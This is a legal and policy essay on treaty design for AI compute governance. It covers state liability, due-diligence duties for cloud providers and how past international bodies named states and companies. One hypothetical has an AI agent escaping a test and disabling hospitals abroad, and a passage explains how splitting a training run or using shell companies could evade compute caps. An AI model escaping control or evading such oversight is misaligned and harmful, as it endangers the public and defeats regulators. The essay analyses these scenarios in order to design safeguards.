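| Suspend the inquiry | Refused. The inquiry may continue |
| Bar further steps, findings and reports | Refused |
| Make the Authority follow due process | Granted |
| Have the Authority explain its procedure and questions | Granted, with reasonable time for the company to answer |
| Prevent either side from aggravating the dispute | Granted, and both sides must also cooperate |
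| Make the companies pay the Authority's costs | Refused. Each side pays its own |

The vote was unanimous. The parallel NORI order applies the same duty of due process to the company's contract extension, according to Transnational Dispute Management's *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc v International Seabed Authority* (2026).

Both sides could welcome parts of the orders. In The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026), chief executive Gerard Barron presented them as confirming the companies' legal rights. This overstates the outcome, because the Chamber decided only that the rights were plausible. Greenpeace correctly points out that the Chamber did not rule on whether the Authority had violated those rights. In *Before Exploitation Begins*, Hong (2026) takes the more balanced view that the orders preserve the Authority's supervisory role and add safeguards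 to it.

The companies gained time even though the Chamber refused to suspend the inquiry. On 29 June, the day the commission's meeting was due to begin, the Chamber's president asked everyone to avoid steps that might undermine a later order. The Authority's agent then told the Chamber that the commission had been advised to put the companies' letters aside. After the order, the Council gave the commission until the end of its mid-2027 session to supply the explanations. The companies may therefore wait more than a year for an explanation of three questions they received in March 2026.

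An American permit could come much sooner. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that The Metals Company expected a US decision by mid-December. An inquiry at that pace would be of little use against an AI training run that takes three months.

### Nauru's position as sponsor

Nauru, whose parliament voted in January 2026 to rename the country Naoero, supported NORI at the tribunal. Its representative also put the government's case to the Council five days before the order (Aingimea (2026), in *Statement by His Excellency David Aingimea*). Nauru accepted that the Authority may investigate, but complained that a sponsor cannot supervise a company if nobody will explain what the company may have done wrong. Nauru had asked to attend the commission's discussions of the inquiry and received no answer, and the Authority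 had opposed its participation in the hearing.

This complaint is reasonable, because the 2011 opinion requires a sponsor to take active steps, and a sponsor can do that better with the Authority's information. But Nauru can also ask NORI the three questions itself, and as the sponsoring state it should have the legal power to insist on answers. When the Secretary-General asked Nauru in May how it would ensure that NORI complied, Nauru replied that it was not yet able to respond in substance. The International Seabed Authority also noted that Nauru's written statement did not mention the US application.

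The revised sponsorship agreement makes Nauru's position harder to defend. Nauru has a duty to help the Authority control activities in the Area, but it has promised a company that it will not obstruct mining outside the Authority's control. If the two conflict, the private agreement does not excuse a breach of the treaty. Nauru could rely on the exception for defending its own rights, or argue that its duties as a sponsor cover only NORI, not NORI's American sister company. The second argument would fail if NORI were helping the American plan.

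Nauru's difficulty is partly economic. A small state that hopes for royalties from one company has little reason to investigate that company, and the company can threaten to find another sponsor. The Chamber feared something similar in 2011, although Nauru has a seabed mining law and participates actively in the Authority's work.

Governments have not settled whether the American route is lawful. The United States is not bound by the convention, and told the Council that it had only announced receiving applications and had not approved any. The Authority's Secretary-General has called any unilateral mining a violation of international law. In July 2026 the members considered asking the Chamber for a new advisory opinion about claims to the Area's minerals, but postponed the decision until 2027.

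### The two models applied to an AI developer

Suppose state A licenses a developer, and one of the developer's agents escapes from a test and shuts down hospitals in state B. The damage comes to $5 billion, of which the developer and its insurer can pay $1.5 billion.

| | Space model | Seabed model |
|---|---|---|
| What B must prove | The agent caused the damage | The developer's wrongful act caused the damage. To reach A, also that A's failure did |
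| Who pays if A was careful | A pays $5 billion and can recover $1.5 billion from the developer | The developer pays $1.5 billion, and nobody pays the rest |
| Who pays if A was careless | The same | The developer pays $1.5 billion, and A may owe up to $3.5 billion |
| Whom an international body can question | Nobody, unless the treaty creates such a body | The developer, under its contract, and A |

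The space model is much better for victims. B deals with one government that can afford to pay, and avoids a dispute about what A's inspectors should have noticed. The model also gives A a reason to go beyond what a court would call reasonable care, because every accident A prevents saves it money. Under the seabed model, A has no financial reason to do more than the standard requires.

Absolute liability would be harder to apply to AI than to satellites, though. Investigators could identify the debris of Cosmos 954 as Soviet. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers may run on a copied or modified model, and B might be unable to show where it came from. A launching state also keeps that status permanently, even if the satellite is later sold. If A were liable forever for every copy of a model that its developer released openly, A would probably forbid open releases. The treaty would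 have to specify when A's liability ends, for example once someone else has substantially retrained the model.

B's claim would also depend on how damage is defined. Under the Liability Convention's definition, B could claim for patients who died and equipment that was destroyed, but possibly not for stolen records or lost income. Australia would have recovered little or nothing for the Medicare intrusion. A liability rule also wouldn't address an oversized training run that had harmed nobody. For that, an AI treaty needs a body that can ask questions before any damage occurs, and the main attraction of the seabed model is that it has one.

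The Authority can question NORI because NORI needs its permission to explore, whereas an AI developer needs no international permission to train a model. The parties to a treaty could introduce such a requirement by agreeing not to license any training run above a certain size unless the developer had signed a contract with the treaty's inspectorate. The contract would require the developer to answer questions and keep records, and the inspectorate could suspend the contract if the developer refused. This arrangement would need fair-hearing rules with deadlines measured in days.

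It is less clear how each model would affect governments' willingness to join. About 100 states, including the United States, Russia and China, have accepted unlimited liability for private companies by joining the Liability Convention, despite the financial risk. But most joined when governments carried out nearly all launches, so they were largely agreeing to pay for their own accidents. In most countries, AI has been a private industry from the start and the possible losses are harder to estimate, so governments would probably ask for a ceiling on their liability.

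A careful state has less liability under the seabed model, which should make the model easier to join. Nauru went ahead with sponsoring NORI after the 2011 opinion made clear that it would not have to guarantee the company's conduct. But low liability has not persuaded the United States to join, because its objections to the convention were mainly about the Authority's powers, the sharing of revenue and the transfer of technology. A government that rejects international control of its AI companies might likewise prefer paying compensation to letting foreign inspectors question them.

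A combination looks more promising than either model alone. The licensing state could be liable without fault up to a fixed sum, which it would recover from the developer through compulsory insurance. A levy on licensed developers could finance a common fund to cover part of the loss above that sum. Before joining, a small state that hosts one large data centre could then estimate the most it might lose. Victims of a very large disaster would still go partly unpaid, because any fund would also have a limit.

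Neither insurance nor a fund would stop a developer from leaving the system. The Metals Company kept its two contracts with the Authority while a sister company applied to a government outside the convention. A licence for an AI developer could prevent this by covering the whole corporate group. A subsidiary in A would then lose its licence if an affiliate trained a forbidden model in a country that had not joined.

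## Which state answers when developer, data centre and customer are in different countries

Cloud computing makes it hard to say which government should issue a licence that covers a whole corporate group. A developer can rent chips in a country where it has no staff, through a firm in a second country, and copy the finished model to a third.

The following hypothetical case gives new roles to the letters used earlier. A company incorporated in State A rents 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a data centre in State B. It rents them through a reseller in State C, a firm that buys computing power in bulk and sells it on. All three states have joined a treaty that limits each training run to 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The treaty requires every party to take all appropriate measures to prevent larger runs. The company secretly exceeds the limit, and State D, another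 party to the treaty, complains.

### What each state could have known

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second. Training never keeps a chip fully busy, so suppose that the chips achieve 40% of that speed, a share that engineers call utilisation:

2,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

That comes to about 6.8 × 10²² operations a day. The run passes the limit of 10²⁴ operations after 14.6 days and reaches three times the limit after about 44 days.

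| When | What the data centre's records could show |
|---|---|
| Before the start | An order for 2,000 linked H100s |
| Day 6 | The chips would have reached 10²⁴ by now at full speed |
| Day 8 | At 40% utilisation, the run is halfway to the limit |
| Day 12 | The run has used 80% of the limit |
| Day 15 | The run passes the limit |
| Day 44 | The run reaches 3 × 10²⁴ |

The data centre's operator could use its billing records to estimate how much computing a customer has done. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that providers already record which chips a customer uses and for how long. Multiplying the chips' speed by the time and an assumed utilisation rate gives an estimate of the number of operations. This is only an upper limit for any single training run, because the customer may have trained several smaller models.

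The data centre operator may not know who the developer is, since its contract is with a reseller. The reseller knows the developer's name and what it paid but may never see the operator's technical records, so someone would have to combine the two sets of records.

B's government knows nothing about the run unless somebody tells it, and a private operator's knowledge does not count as B's. But B could have required operators to report any order for 2,000 linked chips, so D can argue that B should have known before the run began. C could have required the reseller to give the operator its customer's name. A would probably find out last. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the 44-day run would cost about $4.2 million, which might not stand out in a technology company's accounts. A would have known in time only if it had required its companies to declare large runs abroad, or if B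 or C had told it.

### What each state could do

A state can often pass laws about conduct abroad, but it cannot send inspectors or police into another country without permission, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927. Each state in the example therefore has power over a different part of the run.

| Ground | What the state could inspect | What it could order | Whom it could punish |
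|---|---|---|---|
| Territory (B) | The chips, usage logs and electricity records | The operator to stop the run and save its records | The operator, and the company if it has staff or assets in B |
| Nationality (A) | The company's offices, contracts and accounts | The company to stop the run and delete the model | The company and its directors |
| Control over the intermediary (C) | The reseller's contracts and customer records | The reseller to cancel the rental | The reseller |
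| Place where the weights end up | Computers that hold the model | The holder to delete the model or stop using it | The holder, if the law forbids keeping it |

State B, where the data centre is, has the most direct power because its officials can enter the building and have the operator cut the customer off within minutes. It also has the clearest duty under general law, since the Corfu Channel rule concerns a state's own territory. B has less power once the run is over. If the company has no money in B, a court there could fine it and never collect.

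State A can't enter the data centre, but it has more influence over the people who ordered the run. It can forbid its companies to exceed the limit anywhere in the world, demand their records and prosecute their directors. The treaty should expressly require A to do so, because the Chemical Weapons Convention's clause on conduct abroad covers only natural persons, not companies.

The operator may have a foreign parent too. In 2018 the United States passed a law to help its authorities obtain data that American cloud companies store abroad. Under a law like this, the parent's home state might get the logs even if B refused to hand them over, though the operator could then face conflicting orders from two governments.

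C is connected to the run only by a contract. It would be harsh to hold C responsible for a run it could not see, but it is fair to expect C to stop resellers from hiding their customers.

The last ground is the location of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The state where they end up can't prevent training that has already happened, and it breaches the treaty only if the treaty also covers keeping or using the model. The United States briefly had a rule of this kind. In January 2025 it introduced export controls on the weights of advanced closed models (those whose weights are unpublished), according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The United States never enforced the controls, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that it removed them in November 2026.

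### Aid to another state and shared responsibility

D might want to accuse B of helping A. Under Article 16 of the ILC Articles (United Nations, *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001), a state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if it committed the act itself. The article does not fit the example, because the run was the company's act, not A's. A may have supervised the company badly, but B did not help A do that merely by having a data centre.

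If instead A's defence laboratory rents the chips and B's government arranges the electricity, A has broken the treaty itself and B may have aided it. D would have to prove that B knew what the electricity was for. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's summary of the ILC's commentary, B must also have intended the wrongful act to take place, a condition that the article's text does not mention. B's help must have contributed significantly but need not have been essential, so B could not escape responsibility by showing that A would have found power elsewhere. B would be responsible only for its own assistance. D would probably also need A to take part in the case, since the ICJ will not decide a claim that would first require it to rule on the conduct of an absent state.

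Article 47 applies when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, as A and B would be if they ran the laboratory together. D could then bring its claim against either of them, but could not recover more in total than it lost. In the Nauru phosphate case, the ICJ let Nauru sue Australia alone, although Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had administered Nauru jointly. Australia settled in 1993 for A$107 million, and the other two governments each agreed to contribute A$12 million.

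In the example with the private company, A, B and C may each have committed a wrongful act by breaching a separate duty, and D would have to prove each one. If the model caused damage, it is uncertain how much each state would owe. In Corfu Channel, the ICJ ordered Albania to pay for all of Britain's losses, about £844,000, although someone else may have laid the mines. But in a 2022 judgment on the compensation Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Court said that when several actors contribute to an injury, one may have to pay for everything or each may owe a share. A treaty could settle this in advance by letting the victim claim full compensation from any state at fault, as space law does with launching states.

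### What due care could require of cloud providers

The best-developed ideas for supervising cloud customers began as proposals for American law. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) borrows a method from banking. A provider would verify the identity, owners, directors and stated purpose of any customer approaching a set threshold of computing. It would also check anyone to whom the customer sublets the chips, which would reveal the company behind the reseller in C. The system would issue warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would cut off access.

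In the example, the warnings would come on days 8 and 12. After the second warning, the operator would have less than three days to get an answer from a reseller in another time zone. The checks would work better if the operator finished them before switching the chips on.

Heim and colleagues gave providers a larger role. Besides securing their data centres and keeping records, providers would check what customers were doing and help enforce the rules. For instance, a provider could refuse to supply enough computing for a large run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. Heim and colleagues found that software can often distinguish AI training from other work without reading the customer's code or data. Classifiers reached 95% accuracy in one set of experiments, but they warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a false alarm goes to a regulator. Ansari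 (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against customers trying to fool them.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models, and the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in early 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

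Both proposals assumed that few customers would need checking. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the scale of GPT-4, which they said had cost an estimated $50 million to train, and the executive order's threshold was 10²⁶ operations. The treaty limit in the example is a hundred times lower than the executive order's, so many more customers could reach it, some through an ordinary purchase that no senior manager looks at. Providers would therefore need mostly automatic checks, and a small host state would need help from the treaty's inspectorate to audit them.

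Banking also shows that a legal duty may achieve little without enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. If B required customer checks but never penalised an operator for skipping them, D could reasonably say that B had not taken all appropriate measures.

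Luo's *From Compute to Coercion* (2026) connects these measures to international law. A state that already has a duty of due diligence could carry it out by regulating cloud providers, though Luo does not argue that the providers themselves owe a general duty of this kind under international law. The state's demands on a provider would depend on the danger, what is known about it, the provider's control over the infrastructure, the available means and the provider's leverage over the customer. Luo is mainly concerned with influence operations, cyber operations and surveillance that fall short of the use of force, but these factors also suit a training cap. Under them, the operator in B should do more than the reseller in C, because the operator controls the chips and can stop the work. The reseller's main task would be to identify the customer.

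### The US rule on remote access to chips

The main US rule on rented computing power now comes from export control. It is meant to keep advanced chips from rivals and does not limit training runs as such. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that by the mid-2020s Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but could apparently rent them in Southeast Asia.

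The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing to certain foreign companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and Russia. The rule covers access through intermediaries and adds up the capacity of linked data centres that share work.

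The threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 2,000 chips in the example are well above it. If the developer's parent were based in China, the operator in B would need permission from the US government, even though the United States is neither the home state nor the host state. This would apply even if the chips had been in B for years, because the rule treats a change to a restricted use as a new transfer.

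But a developer from most other countries could rent all 2,000 chips without triggering this control. Even a Chinese customer that stayed just under the threshold would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days. A treaty party could not meet its duties merely by copying the US rule, because the rule measures the computing power a customer can use at once, not the total used in a run, which is what the treaty limits.

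Under the US rules described in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier is presumed to know of a violation if a foreign data centre refuses or is unable to provide enough information about its customers. An AI treaty could usefully apply a similar presumption to states, which would go further than the Corfu Channel judgment. A host state that let its data centres keep their customers' identities secret would be presumed to have known about an oversized run, so governments would gain nothing by avoiding the information.

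The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and that the bureau had supported a bill to extend its authority. The House took up that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026, but it has not become law. The bureau still maintains that its existing rules have prohibited some of these rentals since 2023.

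The new US rule on AI chip exports already affects host governments. Data centres that already serve the restricted companies must obtain a licence by mid-February 2027 to continue. The rule also requires licences for many chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and Singapore is studying the details (Garekar 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Malaysia's trade minister had said the week before that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. A host state would need much the same information to enforce a training cap.

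### Shell companies and split runs

Suppose the company in State A has only a mailing address and one director there, while its engineers and investors are in State E. A can strike the company off its register but has no operations to inspect. Egan and Heim would have the provider identify everyone who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. Five investors with 20% each would fall below the ownership threshold, though one of them might still meet the control test. A treaty should therefore treat both the state where the company is incorporated and the state from which it is run as home states. Otherwise developers could choose a lenient home state, much as a mining company might choose a lenient sponsoring state.

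Splitting the run is harder to deal with. The company could train for just over six days at each of seven data centres in seven countries, moving the unfinished model from one to the next. Each operator would count about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, less than half the limit, so the run would never trigger even the first warning. Ansari observes that each provider's billing records cover only that provider.

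Heim and colleagues suggest that providers look at how fast a customer uses computing power, as well as the total. Any of the seven operators could see that 2,000 H100s would pass the limit in 15 days if the customer kept them, and could ask why the customer was leaving after six days. Providers could also compare customer lists. Some cryptographic methods reveal only the names that two lists share, but competing firms would need assurance that doing so did not break antitrust law.

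If no treaty requires the seven host states to share records, probably none of them has failed in its supervision. Only A is connected to the whole run, because its company ordered every part. The treaty could require each host to report large rentals to the customer's home state, which would add them up. Heim and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for American providers, which could report customers from allied countries to those customers' own governments to ease disputes over privacy.

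### Non-party hosts and published weights

If B has not joined the treaty, it has no duty to enforce the limit. A and C still have that duty, and they can forbid their companies to train or arrange oversized runs in B. But to detect violations, they would have to rely on company records, whistleblowers and whatever B chose to tell them.

Article 16 would not make B responsible even if its government knowingly supplied the electricity for a forbidden run by A's defence laboratory, because the same run would not be wrongful for B. The parties' best response would be to put restrictions on chip sales to countries that do not supervise their data centres. This approach, which Heim and colleagues considered, works only while the parties control the supply of the best chips.

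If the company publishes the model's weights on day 45 and people in 60 countries download them, the states that should have stopped the training are still responsible for any failure to do so. It would make little sense to hold 60 governments responsible because their residents downloaded a file that nobody yet knew was unlawful. If the treaty also banned publication, A could punish the company, and the state where the download site operates could order the site to remove the model. Once the treaty body had issued a warning, other states could reasonably be required to stop large commercial services from offering the model, though no government could find every private copy.

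### Host state, home state or both

The drafters could make one state primarily responsible, so that other parties would turn to it first, or give duties to both.

| Primary responsibility | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | It can stop the run and has the best technical evidence | Developers can move to a weaker regulator, and no host sees the whole of a split run |
| Home state | It can add up the company's runs and punish its directors | It cannot enter a foreign data centre, and a shell company may have little presence there |
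| Both | One state's carelessness need not defeat the treaty | Each may leave the work to the other |

Making the host state answer first would suit urgent cases, but many possible hosts are poorly prepared. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) studied jurisdictions where no leading AI developer is based. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. A host-first rule could also seem unfair, because B earns some rent and tax from the data centre while A's company keeps the model.

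A rule that makes the developer's home state answer first would put more of the burden on the United States and China. This would match the burden more closely to the benefits, and both countries have the experts to do the work. But their inspectors could not stop a training run in another country without that country's help, and other states would have to trust the two governments to act against their own companies.

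The law of the sea offers a way to combine the two. In a 2015 advisory opinion on illegal fishing off West Africa, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the coastal state has primary responsibility for preventing such fishing in its waters. The state where a ship is registered must also use due diligence to keep its ships from fishing there illegally, and it is liable for its own lack of care, not for the ship's violation.

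An AI treaty should give each state a specific task. The state hosting the data centre would register large clusters, make operators check their customers and stop suspicious training runs. The developer's home state would ban its companies from oversized runs anywhere, add up the reports from different host states and punish violations. The customer's state would make resellers disclose whom they are buying for. Each state would be responsible for failing at its own task, even if another state had also failed.

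The division would also need deadlines. If B's operator had to report by the end of day 12 and B had to tell A within 24 hours, A would have about a day and a half to question the company before it passed the limit. B should therefore have the power to suspend the run without waiting for A's answer.

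## How international bodies have named states and companies in past findings

When several states and a company all contribute to one breach, an international body has to decide which of them to name. Existing bodies have made that choice in very different ways, often in statements that fall short of a finding. After scientists traced a banned gas largely to eastern China, the parties to the ozone treaty named nobody. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, criticised Britain for dropping an investigation into a British arms company, but did not say whether the company had done anything wrong. Fisheries bodies blacklist ships, while the European Union separately warns the governments that should control them. Two UN bodies have published lists of companies.

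### CFC-11 and the Montreal Protocol

CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, as later amended, required all countries to stop producing it by 2010, with small exceptions. The treaty relies on governments to report their own production and has no counterpart to the OPCW's inspections of chemical plants, so the first evidence of a problem came from atmospheric measurements.

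In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) used measurements from remote stations to find that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that global emissions rose from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, although governments were reporting almost no production. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which suggested a source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with pollutants that come largely from eastern Asia. Changes in air circulation might have made the increase in emissions look up to twice as large as it was, but they still concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

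A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations in South Korea and Japan to narrow down the location. Emissions from eastern mainland China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest, partly because few monitoring stations cover other parts of Asia, Africa and South America.

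Air samples can show which region a gas came from, but not which factory. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, recounts how the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaigning organisation, tried to identify the companies involved by buying and testing chemicals from Chinese suppliers. It found CFC-11 in the mixtures used to make polyurethane foam. At a meeting of the treaty's parties in July 2018, the EIA handed out a report accusing 18 Chinese companies of selling or using the gas.

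China had no formal hearing, but it could speak at every meeting. Its representative said the EIA's data came from unreliable sources and had damaged the reputation of the country's foam industry, and asked the other parties to condemn "baseless accusations against a fellow party". The EIA had accused companies, but China treated this as an accusation against the state. China was more polite about the scientists, though it suggested they could have told the governments concerned before publishing.

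In November 2018, the parties expressed "serious concern" in *Decision XXX/3* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat), asked two expert panels for more information, and asked all parties to enforce the ban and report any possible deviations. A year later, after Rigby and colleagues published their results, the parties adopted *Decision XXXI/3* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat), which asked "any party" that learned it had exceeded its limit to explain the circumstances. Neither decision mentions China or any company. Accelerate Magazine (2019) reported that negotiators disagreed about whether to review the treaty's institutions or focus on accountability and the unanswered questions about illegal production.

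The parties could have named China, as they had named Russia in a 1995 decision on its failure to comply. Each party must ensure that total production of CFC-11 across all its factories stays within its limit, which is now zero apart from exempted uses. This reads like an obligation of result, so careful inspections would be no defence. But the parties had no reliable figure for how much Chinese factories had made, which was a bigger obstacle than the law. China's cooperation also reduced the pressure. Yang credits its inspections, seminars and detailed reports with reassuring the other parties and "avoiding formal attribution and penalty".

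Between August and October 2018, Chinese officials inspected 1,172 companies. They found products containing CFC-11 at ten of them, and also found two production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes of the chemical. A second national campaign followed in summer 2019. The government also gave inspectors portable detectors, offered rewards to whistleblowers, and substantially raised the penalties in 2024. According to The New York Times (2021), the government cracked down on the trade while still denying that there had ever been a serious problem.

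The first criminal conviction suggests that the inspectors missed a lot. According to InforMEA's case summary, *被告单位德清明禾保温材料有限公司、被告人祁尔明污染环境案*, the Minghe insulation company in Zhejiang province bought 849.5 tonnes of CFC-11 between August 2017 and June 2019. This was 28 times the amount at the two production sites, and the company kept buying for eight months after the first campaign ended. The court fined Minghe 700,000 yuan and sent its legal representative, Qi Erming, to prison for ten months. Hou (2020) reported the verdict that April in *Nation sees 1st criminal verdict for pollution harmful to ozone*. The authorities also confiscated 1.4 million yuan in profits, according to EIA's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases*. A Chinese court eventually named a company for conduct that the treaty's parties had discussed without naming anyone.

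Global CFC-11 emissions fell to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes less than in 2018 and close to the level before the rise. Annual emissions from eastern China fell to about 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average. The publicity probably helped, but emissions of two related chemicals in the region had started falling one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 or 2018. Some producers may therefore have stopped before anyone publicly accused them.

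The parties have since worked to detect the next case earlier. They approved $400,000 in 2024 to assess sites for new monitoring stations, and EIA (2025) describes talks on licensing, enforcement and illegal trade that have continued since 2020. They may need the stations soon, because they noted in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/3*, also from 2024, that levels of another gas, HFC-23, were substantially higher than expected from their own reports.

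### Britain and the dropped BAE investigation

The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 requires each party to make it a crime to bribe foreign officials, which companies usually do to win contracts. Governments enforce the treaty by reviewing one another. Officials from two countries examine a third, and then the Working Group on Bribery, which includes all the parties, adopts a report. In it, the group assesses the examined state's laws and how well that state pursues companies, but leaves the courts to decide whether a particular company is guilty.

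In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped its investigation into whether BAE Systems had paid bribes in connection with Al Yamamah, a large arms deal with Saudi Arabia. BAE denied the allegation. According to The Independent, the government said Saudi Arabia might otherwise stop cooperating on national security. Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention forbids states to let economic interests, relations with another state or the identity of those involved influence such decisions, but it does not mention national security.

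The working group criticised the decision within weeks. In March 2007, the OECD announced that the group had reaffirmed its "serious concerns" and would examine Britain again (OECD 2007). For the resulting report, *United Kingdom* (OECD 2008), examiners from Canada and France sent 125 questions, spent three days in London and gave Britain a draft to comment on. Britain left many questions unanswered, including some about BAE. But campaigners had meanwhile challenged the decision in the English courts, where the government had to release internal papers containing much of the information the examiners wanted.

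The papers showed that ministers had urged prosecutors to consider British exports and relations with Saudi Arabia. Tony Blair, the prime minister, had told the attorney general that the case presented a "critical difficulty" for talks on selling Typhoon fighter jets, though he based his formal argument on national security. The Serious Fraud Office had never consulted the security services directly. It had relied mainly on the British ambassador, who had apparently taken part in the jet negotiations. Britain replied that only the prosecutor's own reasons counted, and that it was not the OECD's role to police what other officials had thought or said. The examiners disagreed and concluded that the government had not tried hard enough to find an alternative to dropping the case.

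Even so, they stopped short of accusing Britain of a breach. They declined to decide how far Article 5 allows for national security, and wrote that the new evidence had "reinforced and intensified" the group's concerns about whether the decision was consistent with the convention. The House of Lords had by then ruled the decision lawful under English law, but this did not ease their concerns. The Corner House's *International Watchdog Criticises Cancellation of BAE Investigation* (2008) described the report as finding that Britain had breached its obligations, which goes further than the text. The report also expressly does not address the merits of the case against BAE.

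The working group demanded quarterly written progress reports and reserved the right to send examiners back. It also warned that British companies might face closer checks from business partners and development banks until the law improved. Those checks would have affected companies that nobody had accused of anything, but the warning gave British business a reason to support reform.

Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010. The act makes a company criminally liable for failing to prevent bribery by people acting for it, unless it had adequate procedures to stop them. Australia is now considering a similar offence for AI companies. The review was only partly responsible for the act, since the government's law reform body was already preparing a bill and the government had first promised a law in June 2000 (Transparency International UK, 2008). The group had asked for one in every review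 since 1999.

Britain never reopened the Saudi investigation. In 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to make false statements to the government and paid a $400 million fine, and in Britain it admitted failing to keep proper accounts of payments in Tanzania. Neither conviction was for bribery. The working group remained concerned about political influence on prosecutors long after the case. In the OECD's *United Kingdom Phase 4* (2021), it rated a recommendation on the independence of bribery investigations as only partially implemented.

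A similar review could be useful under an AI treaty. A government that dropped an investigation into its leading developer would probably cite national security too. Other governments could then ask what alternatives it had considered, and they would not have to prove what the developer did.

### Blacklisted ships and warned governments

About a dozen treaty organisations manage fishing on the high seas, and most keep a blacklist of ships that have fished illegally. A member government usually proposes a ship and supplies the evidence, such as aerial photographs, satellite tracks or catch records. The organisation sends the evidence to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, and asks it to comment. Members then decide at their annual meeting whether to list the ship. They deny a listed ship fishing licences and most port services, and the organisations often copy one another's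 lists. A flag state can have a ship removed by showing that it has punished the owner properly, or that the ship has been sold to someone unconnected with the offence.

The process protects the flag state better than the owner, who often has to rely on that state to pass on the accusation and argue the case. The flag state may also be able to block the listing. In January 2020 a New Zealand air force patrol photographed a Russian ship, the *Palmer*, in a closed part of the Ross Sea off Antarctica. Russia disputed the evidence and, as a member of the Antarctic organisation, which decides by consensus, kept the ship off the list.

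Blacklisting can also fail after a ship is listed. The Antarctic organisation listed the *Thunder*, which poached toothfish, in 2006, but the ship changed its name and flag several times and kept fishing for years. At the end of 2014 the campaign group Sea Shepherd found it in the Southern Ocean and followed it for 110 days, until it sank off São Tomé and Príncipe in April 2015, probably because the crew scuttled it. A court there convicted the captain and two engineers. Nigeria, whose flag the ship was flying when the chase began, struck it from its register, which ended Nigeria's connection with the ship but punished no one. An AI developer could change its name and country of incorporation even more easily, so a list of developers would have to track the people who control them.

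The European Union directs its own measures at governments. Under fishing rules in force since 2010, the European Commission can issue a country a warning, known as a yellow card, that it is failing in its duties under international law as a flag, port, coastal or market state. The Commission publishes its reasons, proposes an action plan and usually gives the country at least six months to respond. If the country does too little, it can get a red card, and EU members must then refuse fish caught by its ships, including ships that have never broken a rule.

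There is good evidence that these warnings change national law. The EU issued its first yellow cards, to eight countries, in November 2012. By the end of 2016 it had withdrawn its measures against seven of them, including three it had gone on to ban. The eighth, Cambodia, was still banned in 2025. South Korea and the Philippines rewrote their fisheries laws and raised their penalties before the EU lifted their warnings in April 2015. Thailand, warned that month, replaced its fisheries law within the year and began tracking its larger boats by satellite. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2022 that the system had led to useful reforms in most of the countries concerned.

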